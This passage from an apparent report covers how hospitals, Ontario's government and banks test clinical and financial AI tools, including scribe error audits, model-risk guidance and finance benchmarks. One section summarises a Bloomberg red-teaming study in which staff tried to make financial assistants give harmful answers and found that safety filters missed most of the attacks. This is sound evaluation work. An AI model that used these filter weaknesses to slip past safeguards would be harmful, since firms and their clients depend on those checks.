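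The effect of a clinical AI tool depends a lot on what staff do with its output. UC San Diego Health found that deaths from sepsis fell by 17% after its emergency departments began using an AI model. In an article republished by UC San Diego Health, its chief medical officer, Christopher Longhurst, credited the algorithm with only 20% or 30% of the improvement and local work with the rest, such as training clinicians and sending each alert to a central team as well as to the ward. The split is an executive's estimate rather than a measurement, but differences in local work could plausibly explain why two hospitals with the same software might get different results.

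A successful pilot can also make a tool look worse. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. In the silent run, 30% of its flags are right. Once staff respond to the flags, they prevent 15 of the 30 cases, so only 15% of the flagged patients deteriorate. A hospital that looked only at the tool's accuracy might switch it off even though it was helping patients.

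To avoid this mistake, the hospital has to compare patients treated with and without the tool. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer random assignment where possible. Otherwise, a hospital can introduce the tool ward by ward, or compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Patients on either side of the threshold should be nearly alike except for the alert.

Hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after the pilot. Vanderbilt Health tracks more than 300 live models on a dashboard that flags signs of bias or declining accuracy, according to Digital Health Insights' *5 practical steps to successful clinical AI deployment* (2026). *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider revalidating a system whenever someone changes its model, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions.

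### Why results differ between hospitals

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known example of a tool that did worse in hospitals' own tests than in the vendor's, but other tools show the same pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The figures below are AUCs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

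| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration tool was almost exactly right overall, but relying on the combined figure would still have misled some hospitals. The tool's scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

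Differences between patients explain some of the gaps. The readmission tool scored 0.72 to 0.76 on general patients at three Duke hospitals. It scored 0.51, hardly better than chance, on patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics. The comparison is also less fair to the end-of-life tool than it looks, because two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third study, of more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over, got 0.82, which was still below Epic's 0.89, but the gap was about half as large.

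The deterioration tool predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, but hospitals also differ in which patients they move. A hospital with few intensive care beds may keep a patient on the ward whom another would move, so the tool could be right about the patient's condition and still predict the wrong outcome.

Even if a tool catches the same share of cases at every hospital, the share of its alerts that are correct can vary widely. A tool might catch half of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flag 9% of the others. At a hospital where 2% of patients deteriorate, it would produce 10 correct alerts and about 88 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 10% of its alerts would be correct. At a hospital where 10% deteriorate, it would produce 50 correct alerts and 81 false ones, so 38% would be correct. Nurses at the first hospital would have much more reason to ignore the alerts.

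### How many hospitals test

The main evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. In 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their records systems. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital systems or built their own models.

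Hospitals outside the 44% may still have tested some of their models for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the same survey for the federal health department and got nearly the same figures by counting only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Including those that had tested only some or a few raises the shares to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

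By the stricter count, testing increased in 2024, but almost entirely at hospitals that belong to larger systems:

| Tested most or all models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hospitals in a system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Bias, hospitals in a system | 46% | 62% |
| Bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

The gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The small fall in testing among independent hospitals may be chance, since only 37% of them used predictive AI in 2024, but there is no sign that they were catching up.

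Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 checked most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them in use. A third did none of these for most of their models, and the rest did one or two.

These figures depend on what one person at each hospital reported, and only about half of hospitals replied. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked them for bias. The survey did not cover how good the tests were.

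Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from about 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. They reported no testing rates, and the earlier survey questions about testing covered only predictive models, so the surveys give no national figure for how many hospitals test their generative tools.

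A smaller, more recent survey found that 92% of health systems evaluated AI from outside vendors before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated platform for doing so. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system in Pittsburgh, and the research company KLAS reported these results in August 2026 (UPMC, *Validation and Trust*, 2026).

The survey covered 25 executives, so the 92% is 23 people and the 44% is 11. Even if the executives had been a random sample, the true share that test could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. "Evaluate" also covered a wide range of practices. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that some organisations ran formal test cases and required managers to sign off the results, while others tried the product in a limited pilot. Some executives found it hard to test AI that a vendor had built into a larger product. UPMC promotes Ahavi, its own platform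 for testing AI, alongside the results, so it benefits if readers conclude that hospitals need such a platform.

### Staff, money and shared data

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), published in March by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, sets out the many tasks a hospital takes on when it adopts a clinical AI tool, though it does not estimate their cost. Each tool, even one supplied by a vendor, needs one owner who knows the clinical work and another who understands the technology. These owners test the tool locally, write a plan for its risks, decide which results would lead the hospital to pause it, and work out how staff would manage without it. A separate team, with different people if possible, reviews all this.

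At Bryan Health in Nebraska, a workgroup decides which AI tools need a full review, so that staff spend less time on a scheduling assistant than on a diagnostic tool. A full review has 60 questions, 12 written by each of five groups covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data.

Monitoring also takes staff time every year. If it took two hours per model each month, Vanderbilt's 300 models would need 7,200 hours a year, the work of about four full-time staff. A hospital with ten models would need only 240 hours, but it would still have to find someone with the right skills.

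Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to test a model on its own. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 2% of them develop sepsis. A six-month silent run would include about ten cases, too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The hospital could run the test for years, but the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. It could instead combine its results with those of similar hospitals.

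Joyce and colleagues propose several ways to share the work. Many health systems already keep an inventory of their AI tools that lists each tool's version, known risks and monitoring, and they could share parts of it with other hospitals. Registries could collect results from many hospitals automatically. The American College of Radiology already runs one, which sends each hospital its own results and can reveal a decline in a tool's performance sooner than a single hospital could detect it. Hospitals may fear that a shared report of an AI error will be used in a lawsuit, so Joyce and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share such reports.

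These proposals came out of a workshop and interviews with health systems, AI companies and regulators. One author works for Duke Health's AI governance programme. The paper reflects well-staffed organisations' view of good practice, and nobody has shown that a 25-bed hospital could do all of it. Nong has suggested a more direct form of help, modelled on the regional centres the federal government once set up to help medical practices and hospitals adopt electronic records.

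### Outside assurance laboratories

Another proposal was to do much of the testing centrally. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, backed a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test clinical AI on data from varied groups of patients. Under President Biden, senior officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal office for health IT supported the idea. Laboratories with large numbers of cases would have been very useful to hospitals that see too few cases of a condition, such as sepsis, to test a tool reliably themselves.

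The main objection was conflicts of interest. Microsoft and Google belonged to CHAI and sell AI to hospitals. The large academic hospitals best equipped to run a laboratory often develop AI themselves. A start-up might therefore have had to submit its product to a competitor or a competitor's partner. Republican members of Congress raised this concern in 2024. A laboratory could refuse to test products in which it had a stake, but few institutions have the patient data and skills for testing without having a stake in some AI product.

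Longhurst had a different reservation and called the laboratories "necessary but not sufficient". Even a varied national dataset might not represent the patients at a particular hospital, and no laboratory can test how that hospital's staff will respond to an alert.

The plan lost its federal support under President Trump, whose health department distanced itself from CHAI in 2025. CHAI worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, on guidance for using AI responsibly. Joyce and colleagues still see a role for CHAI in developing common practices, but the shared infrastructure they describe is made up of registries and networks for exchanging experience. These are less open to the criticism that competitors are judging each other, but they collect results only after hospitals have started using a tool.

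### Epic's validation software

Epic launched software in 2024 that hospitals can use to test AI models themselves. An article republished by UC San Diego Health describes the company's plans shortly before the launch. The software gathers data on a model's predictions and patients' outcomes, then shows the results by age, sex, race and other characteristics. Seth Hain, Epic's head of research and development, said that preparing the data is the most time-consuming part of validation and that the software would do this automatically. Epic also planned to publish the template and data format so that hospitals could use them for their own models and those of other vendors.

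The software could help a hospital that has no data scientists test AI models on its own patients. Longhurst welcomed it because it would let UC San Diego Health check locally how vendors' models and the health system's own models affected patients. The health system has also piloted Epic's AI, so Longhurst is not a neutral observer.

One objection to validation software concerns who chooses its definitions. With the first sepsis model, Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed mainly about what counted as sepsis and when it began. If the software used a flawed definition by default, every hospital that accepted it would get the same misleading result, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

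Epic also competes with some of the vendors whose models its software can assess. It holds about 41% of the American market for hospital records systems, according to Patel and colleagues, so a small vendor would have trouble avoiding its measurements. This is not evidence that Epic has favoured its own products. A public template makes favouritism easier to detect if someone with the right skills checks.

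In 2024, 80% of hospitals using Epic, the leading records system, had checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. Epic's testing software can't explain much of that gap, because it came out while the survey was under way and the gap was already 16 points in 2023. Epic's customers may be larger or richer, which could explain some of the difference.

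A hospital can use sepsis software without trusting it completely. Its doctors could read 100 patient records, decide for themselves which patients had sepsis and when it began, and compare their answers with the software's.

### AI scribes: time and burnout

An AI scribe uses the audio of a consultation to draft the visit note, which the doctor checks and signs. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of American hospitals used such software in 2025, making it their most common use of AI. Many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues note, so a hospital's own test may be the only independent check before doctors start using one.

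*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes one of the better trials. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. On a scale from 0 to 400, the physicians' ratings of their own workload fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Work exhaustion also fell. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

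The time savings were smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes on each note would save just under ten minutes a day. The scribes also made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct.

A much larger study, which did not use random assignment, found a similar saving. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the records system overall.

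The most striking results come from weaker study designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and the tool's novelty may have affected the answers after only a month. The benefit is less certain when burnout studies are pooled. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the range of effects that a new hospital could expect includes no improvement. A hospital buying scribes to keep its doctors from leaving therefore has good reason to run its own trial, with some doctors starting later than others.

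### AI scribes: errors, omissions and billing

A hospital also has to check the notes for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the notes, or 4.7%, for four kinds of error: hallucinations, bias, omissions and material that did not belong in the note. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could have caused if left uncorrected.

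This method is easy to repeat, but it depends on the doctor's memory. A doctor who reads a note at the end of the day may notice an invented symptom but not notice that the note leaves out something the patient mentioned in passing. The pilot also used the vendor's figure for how much of each note the doctors had edited. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a low figure can mean either that the notes were accurate or that the doctors hardly read them.

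The hospital could measure omissions properly by having a second clinician listen to a recording of the visit, with the patient's consent, and list what the note should contain before reading the note. At 30 minutes each, 200 visits would take 100 hours. Using actors as patients would avoid the privacy problem and let the hospital test several scribes on the same visit, but scripted conversations are usually tidier than real ones.

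The evidence on billing is thinner than the evidence on time. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study in which clinicians with AI scribes saw modestly more patients each week, which would bring in more revenue. A scribe could also raise the price of each visit, because American insurers pay more for complicated visits and a fuller note can support a higher billing code. The higher code might reflect work the doctor did but used to leave out of the notes, or the software might be making a routine visit look complicated.

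Suppose a clinic has 20,000 visits a year and the scribe moves 5% of them from a $90 code to a $130 code. Insurers and patients then pay the clinic an extra $40,000 a year, whether or not the new codes are right. The clinic could check them by asking billing specialists to code a sample of visits from the recordings alone, then comparing their codes with those it billed. But it has little financial reason to do this, because it might lose revenue if the new codes are wrong.

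### Ontario's list of approved scribes

A test may count for little in the final decision, as it did in Ontario. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, assessed AI scribes and approved 20 vendors for doctors to buy from. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) concluded that the scribes "were not evaluated adequately".

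Evaluators tested 20 AI notetakers for doctors on two simulated consultations each. All 20 made a mistake in at least one consultation. Nine hallucinated information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives matching figures for hallucinations and incorrect information but puts incomplete notes or omissions at 30%, compared with the 85% implied by 17 out of 20. The two figures may cover different kinds of omission.

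The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a vendor's total score, while a presence in Ontario was worth as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. If two vendors had scored the same on everything else, one with worthless notes and a strong local presence could therefore have beaten one with perfect notes and no local presence by 26 points. A minimum standard for accuracy would have prevented this by ruling out any vendor that failed it, whatever its other scores.

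Supply Ontario also did not enforce its paperwork rules. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that 11 of the 20 vendors had not submitted the outside reports or security certificate it asked for, and five had not submitted required assessments of privacy or security risks. A group of doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) that this reliance on vendors' unverified statements was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

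Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred while the government was reviewing the scribes and not in doctors' appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of the errors the auditor counted, and no harm to patients was reported. But the government then approved the products that had made those errors, and more than 5,000 physicians were taking part in the programme by the time of the audit. The tests, which took place before the approvals in 2024, used two consultations per product. That is far too few to estimate how often each scribe makes errors, and the vendors have probably updated their software since. Supply Ontario agreed or partly agreed to all five of the auditor's recommendations on buying AI.

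## How banks test financial AI

Banks tested models long before they bought generative AI. They use statistical models to approve loans, estimate losses and flag suspicious payments, and one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of decisions. Large banks therefore employ people to look for faults in models, including models from vendors. This work, called model validation, is more formal than most of the testing at law firms and hospitals.

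### Model validation and effective challenge

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out the method for validating models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. Under SR 11-7, validators check whether a model's design is sound, whether it keeps working in use, and whether its predictions match what happens.

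Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. The bank's validators ask the vendor why the model uses particular inputs and whether the businesses in the training data resemble its own borrowers. They then change one input slightly, for instance by cutting a shop's revenue by 1%. If the estimated risk doubles, the model is unstable. They can also run a second model on the same applications and investigate the cases where the two disagree.

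Once the bank has made some loans, the validators can compare the forecasts with the results, which is called back-testing. If each of 5,000 borrowers had a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If the defaults were independent, the usual variation around that figure would be:

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 10

A total of 140 would exceed the forecast by four times the usual variation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But businesses often fail together in a recession, so the validators would still have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. They also track how often loan officers overrule the model. If officers do so often, or if their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision.

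The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They need the right incentives, enough technical skill, and enough influence in the bank. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in its approval. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and the bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix.

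A bank that followed SR 11-7 could get information from the person who argued for a tool, but someone else would judge the tool, whereas in a law firm the partner who argued for it may also run its trial. The 2011 guidance also warns against relying on users to complain, because they are less likely to question a model whose errors benefit them. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on reported profits has little reason to object to a model that overstates them.

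### What changed on 17 April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), covered every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowances for size and complexity.

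SR 26-2 keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge from the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, but gives banks more freedom in how they do them. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model and its importance. SR 11-7 also devoted several paragraphs to the independence of validators. SR 26-2 still mentions "sufficient independence", but says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

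The largest change may be in enforcement. Under SR 26-2, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but Congress's audit office concluded that it was legally a rule, according to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

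### More or less work for banks that buy models

SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The consultancy Charles River Associates argued in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the new guidance sets a higher standard for vendor models, and called the vendor section "arguably, the most consequential part of the guidance". The full text of SR 26-2 gives limited support to that reading.

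| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | The bank should require evidence on the product's design and intended use, and the vendor should supply test results and known limits | The bank develops an understanding of the model's concept, design, development data and performance |
| Validation | The bank validates its own use, relying more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models if the code is secret | Bank staff or outsiders validate the product |
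| Development data | The bank assesses whether the data represent its own situation | The bank develops an understanding of the data |
| Monitoring | The vendor monitors performance and tells its clients, and the bank monitors its own results | The bank monitors its own results |
| Customisation | The bank documents and justifies its choices | The bank documents, justifies and evaluates its changes |
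| Loss of the vendor | The bank has a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The vendor section of SR 11-7 uses "should" 11 times, while the vendor section of SR 26-2 describes "sound practice" and never uses the word. Nearly everything in the newer section was already in SR 11-7. SR 26-2 explicitly names a vendor model's conceptual soundness, which SR 11-7 covered by applying the same principles to bought models as to a bank's own. The written guidance therefore gives a bank that buys models fewer specific duties than before.

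CRA argues more convincingly that a bank free to choose how much to test must be able to defend its choice, which may take more thought than following a list. CRA also sells help with overseeing vendor models, so it gains if banks believe the work has grown. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a community bank has little power to make a large vendor explain its product. CRA suggests that small banks could share validation work, much as small law firms might split the cost of a test.

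### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but older kinds of machine learning remain covered. If a bank uses a statistical model to flag suspicious payments and a chatbot to summarise the flagged cases, the guidance applies to the statistical model but not the chatbot. Banks will often find it hard to tell what is covered, because an agent may use a traditional model as one step in a longer task.

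Banks still have some responsibility for tools excluded from the guidance. In the same footnote, the agencies say they expect banks to use their existing risk management to guide the controls on these tools. The agencies also plan to ask banks how they use and manage AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Most banks had already decided not to validate Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants. They classified the assistants as productivity tools instead of models, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. This let them deploy the tools quickly. The classification had some basis in SR 11-7, whose definition of a model covered only methods with quantitative output, because Copilot mostly writes text. But SR 11-7 also called for rigorous controls on qualitative methods outside that definition, so the classification did not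 justify skipping testing altogether.

Before the supervisors withdrew SR 11-7, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated generative tools by default, including assistants such as Copilot, according to Risk.net.

The head of AI at another large global bank told Risk.net that Copilot should not be validated at all, because "you cannot validate a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general model that other products are built on. The objection has some merit, because validators cannot trace why such a model wrote a particular sentence, and it may answer the same question differently each time. A meeting summary, unlike a loan forecast, also has no later outcome to check it against.

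Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk manager at Citi, agrees that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But he argues that banks should still classify generative systems, and each application built on them, as models and validate them before use. The aim would be to identify and manage risks such as hallucination. He would add other controls, including a library of approved prompts and human review, which he considers the most important protection against hallucination.

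The two sides disagree less than it seems because they are partly talking about different things. A bank can test Copilot on questions about its own lending policy, much as a careful law firm would, and find out whether it is good enough for that job, but it cannot establish that the underlying model is sound for every purpose. Sharma based the proposal on real tests but kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works.

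Human reviewers can also miss errors. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) warns that generated text can get a trend right while badly misstating the details, especially financial figures. A reviewer who knows that profits rose may approve a summary without noticing that it gives the wrong amount. A bank could test its reviewers by planting such errors in a few summaries and counting how many they catch.

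### Whether banks test because they must

Differences between banks suggest that regulation is only part of the reason they test. SR 11-7 applied to all the large American banks, but only a minority validated Copilot. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs may have thought the tests were worth doing, or they may have been more cautious about how supervisors would interpret the rule. Their reported practice dates from before the change, so it doesn't show whether they would test without any rule.

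Banks also have reasons to expect new rules. Risk.net notes that supervisors let the industry develop its own practice before they wrote SR 11-7, and expects the same to happen with generative AI. The writer in American Banker predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems and who provides the effective challenge. A bank that keeps validating these systems may therefore be preparing for the next rule, even if the tests do not yet pay for themselves.

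Canadian rules give international banks a further reason to test their AI tools. Canada's bank supervisor published a guideline on model risk, E-23, in 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. According to CRA, the guideline treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, including AI whose workings are opaque. A bank would therefore find it hard to exempt an AI assistant by calling it a productivity tool. CRA advises banks that work in several countries to keep one model inventory and follow the strictest rule wherever their activities overlap. An American bank with a large Canadian business might then keep validating its chatbots whatever the US government decides.

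### The Finance Agent Benchmark

Banks can learn something about testing generative tools from the many public benchmarks now available for finance. *FrontierFinance* (2026), itself a benchmark, cites at least nine others from 2025 and 2026. The Finance Agent Benchmark from Vals AI was one of the earliest to test agents on analysts' work. Vals AI sells evaluations to businesses and model developers.

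*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes 537 questions about the public filings of American companies. People with experience at banks, hedge funds and private equity firms chose the kinds of task and wrote the questions, and another expert checked each one. The experts rated 282 questions as easy, 141 as medium and 114 as hard. An easy question might ask for a company's revenue in one quarter, while a hard one asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a limit on its debt.

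Each model worked as an agent that could search the web and the American securities regulator's database, and read and store documents. GPT-4o split each expert's answer into separate points, which the researchers reviewed. A model then marked each agent's answer by checking whether it included those points and whether it contradicted the expert's answer.

For example, one question is how the profit per vehicle at Carvana, an online car dealer, changed between 2019 and 2024. The expert's answer, which has five points, is that profit per vehicle rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of greater efficiency and new products such as loan fees. An answer had to include all five points to count as correct, so one with the right figures could still fail for leaving out the loan fees.

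The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%, and the paper reports that no model passed 50%. Those scores are averages that give each of the nine kinds of task equal weight. By the share of all questions answered correctly, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode came first with 52.0%, and o3 scored 51.4%. Both leads are too small to mean much. A bank would want to reweight the scores to match its own mix of work.

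On average, o3 took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, while an expert took 17 minutes and cost $25.66. The paper refers to a substantial gap between AI and human experts, but its results give no accuracy score for experts working without the answers, so the size of that gap is unknown.

A cheap answer can still be expensive if someone has to check it. Suppose checking takes an expert half as long as answering, and the expert redoes every question that o3 got wrong. The average cost per question would be:

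$3.79 + $12.83 + 48.6% × $25.66 ≈ $29.09

That is more than it would cost to have the expert do the work from the start. On these assumptions, the tool saves money only if it gets more than about 65% of questions right. If checking took a quarter of the time, the tool would break even at about 40%.

### Later scores

Vals AI updated the questions and marking for its Finance Agent benchmark at the start of 2026. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 64.37%, on version 1.1. *Finance Agent v1.1* also credits an unnamed "Global Systemically Important Bank", one whose failure could damage the world economy, with helping to create the dataset. It does not describe the bank's role, but the bank's involvement makes the benchmark partly a buyer's test.

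Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) is harder than the first version. It has 927 questions, and Vals AI scores models on 450 that it keeps private. An answer that misses a "dealbreaker" point gets no credit, while other answers can earn partial credit. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mark the answers together, and each agent attempts the whole test three times.

By 29 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%. The best score for each kind of task varied widely:

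| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Analysing company earnings | 84.8% |
| Finding and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% |
| Comparing the value of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Analysing past acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Building financial models | 34.5% |

The scores of 46.8% in 2025 and 65.40% in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the questions became harder and the marking changed. The real improvement could be larger than the difference of about 19 points. The share of answers that met every point is also uncertain, because Vals reports the highest share as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. Vals has since replaced this version of the test with v2.1.

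The ranking can help a bank's purchasing staff compare models on score and price. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% at $9.03 per question, and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.85% at $0.10. With 450 questions, a gap of less than one point could easily be due to chance, so a bank would want a better reason than this score to pay about 90 times as much.

But the benchmark tests models with Vals's own tools rather than the products that banks buy, and it uses only public documents. Every question in the second version also has a single correct answer, so a bank would have to run its own tests of whether a model declines to answer when it should.

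### Harms specific to finance

An accurate answer can still break a bank's rules. If a client asks a broker's chatbot which shares to buy, a sensible reply may count as investment advice that the broker must supervise. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed such problems for investment firms, brokers and their vendors in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. Most of the team worked at Bloomberg, one of those vendors.

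Their list has 14 categories. Some would appear on any company's list, including offensive language, discrimination, defamation, personal information and attempts to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. Others depend on financial rules:

- Impartiality covers recommendations to buy or sell, price forecasts, and suggestions about which broker to use.
- Financial misconduct covers market manipulation, bribery, non-public information, and telling one market participant what another is doing.
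- Confidential disclosure covers sensitive business information from clients or other parties.
- Counterfactual narrative covers answers built on a false premise, as distinct from a legitimate "what if" analysis.

The list also includes irrelevant answers and advice on non-financial subjects such as medicine. Two open categories leave room for rules specific to a country or product. The list covers only what can be seen in the text, so it omits the risk of many firms relying on the same model and making the same bad trade.

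Gehrmann and colleagues then tested four freely available safety filters, models that flag harmful content in a user's question or a system's answer. The data came from four exercises in which trained staff tried to make financial question-answering systems produce harmful answers. At least three people labelled most of the examples. Of 10,400 questions, 5,898 broke at least one rule on the list. The researchers also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag.

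They ran each filter with its normal instructions and again with instructions that described the financial categories.

| Filter | Harmful questions caught, normal | False alarms, normal | Harmful questions caught, expanded | False alarms, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

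With its normal instructions, even the best filter missed nearly four in five of the harmful questions. The expanded instructions helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. Suppose a bank's staff ask 10,000 questions a day and ten of them break the rules. At these rates, ShieldGemma would catch three or four of the ten but block nearly 3,300 harmless questions, and staff would soon look for a way around it.

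The filters did worse on the systems' answers. With normal instructions, they caught between 1% and 12% of the harmful answers, perhaps because the answers were long and the problems subtle. None of the filters flagged a question about how to keep evidence of non-compliance out of a quarterly disclosure.

A general filter unsurprisingly allows "Should I buy SPY today?", since most companies would consider this question about a popular fund harmless. Violence, weapons and similar subjects make a fairer test because the filters were built to catch them. The developers of three filters had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.94 on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The same filters scored between 0.34 and 0.58 on the matching category in the Bloomberg data. Definitions differed somewhat, but the researchers did not think this explained most of the drop.

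These filters date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Bloomberg's staff chose the categories and wrote the attacks, and Bloomberg benefits if financial firms conclude that they need specialised products. A bank can check the finding with only a few hundred questions of its own. Those questions would need to include harmless ones that sound alarming, because a filter that blocks every mention of child labour would also stop an analyst from asking whether a company has a history of using it.

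## What buyers do with the results, and whether vendors respond

A buyer that has tested a tool can reject it, limit its uses or buy it on conditions. Suppose a law firm finds that a research tool does well on federal law but often misses differences between states. The firm could reject the tool or allow it only for federal research. Limiting the tool keeps much of the benefit, but it works only if lawyers remember the limit or the software enforces it.

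The firm should choose its pass mark before it sees any results, so that nobody lowers it for a favourite product. It also has to allow for chance in the results. Suppose it will accept serious errors in no more than 5% of answers, and a tool makes 6 in 200. The measured rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 6.4%, so the tool's true rate could still be over the limit. For the whole interval to fall below 5%, the tool could make no more than three serious errors in 200.

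### Writing the test into the contract

A contract can require the vendor to keep the tool performing as well as it did when the buyer tested it. Useful terms include a limit on errors, notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, a right to retest, and a right to leave or pay less if the tool fails.

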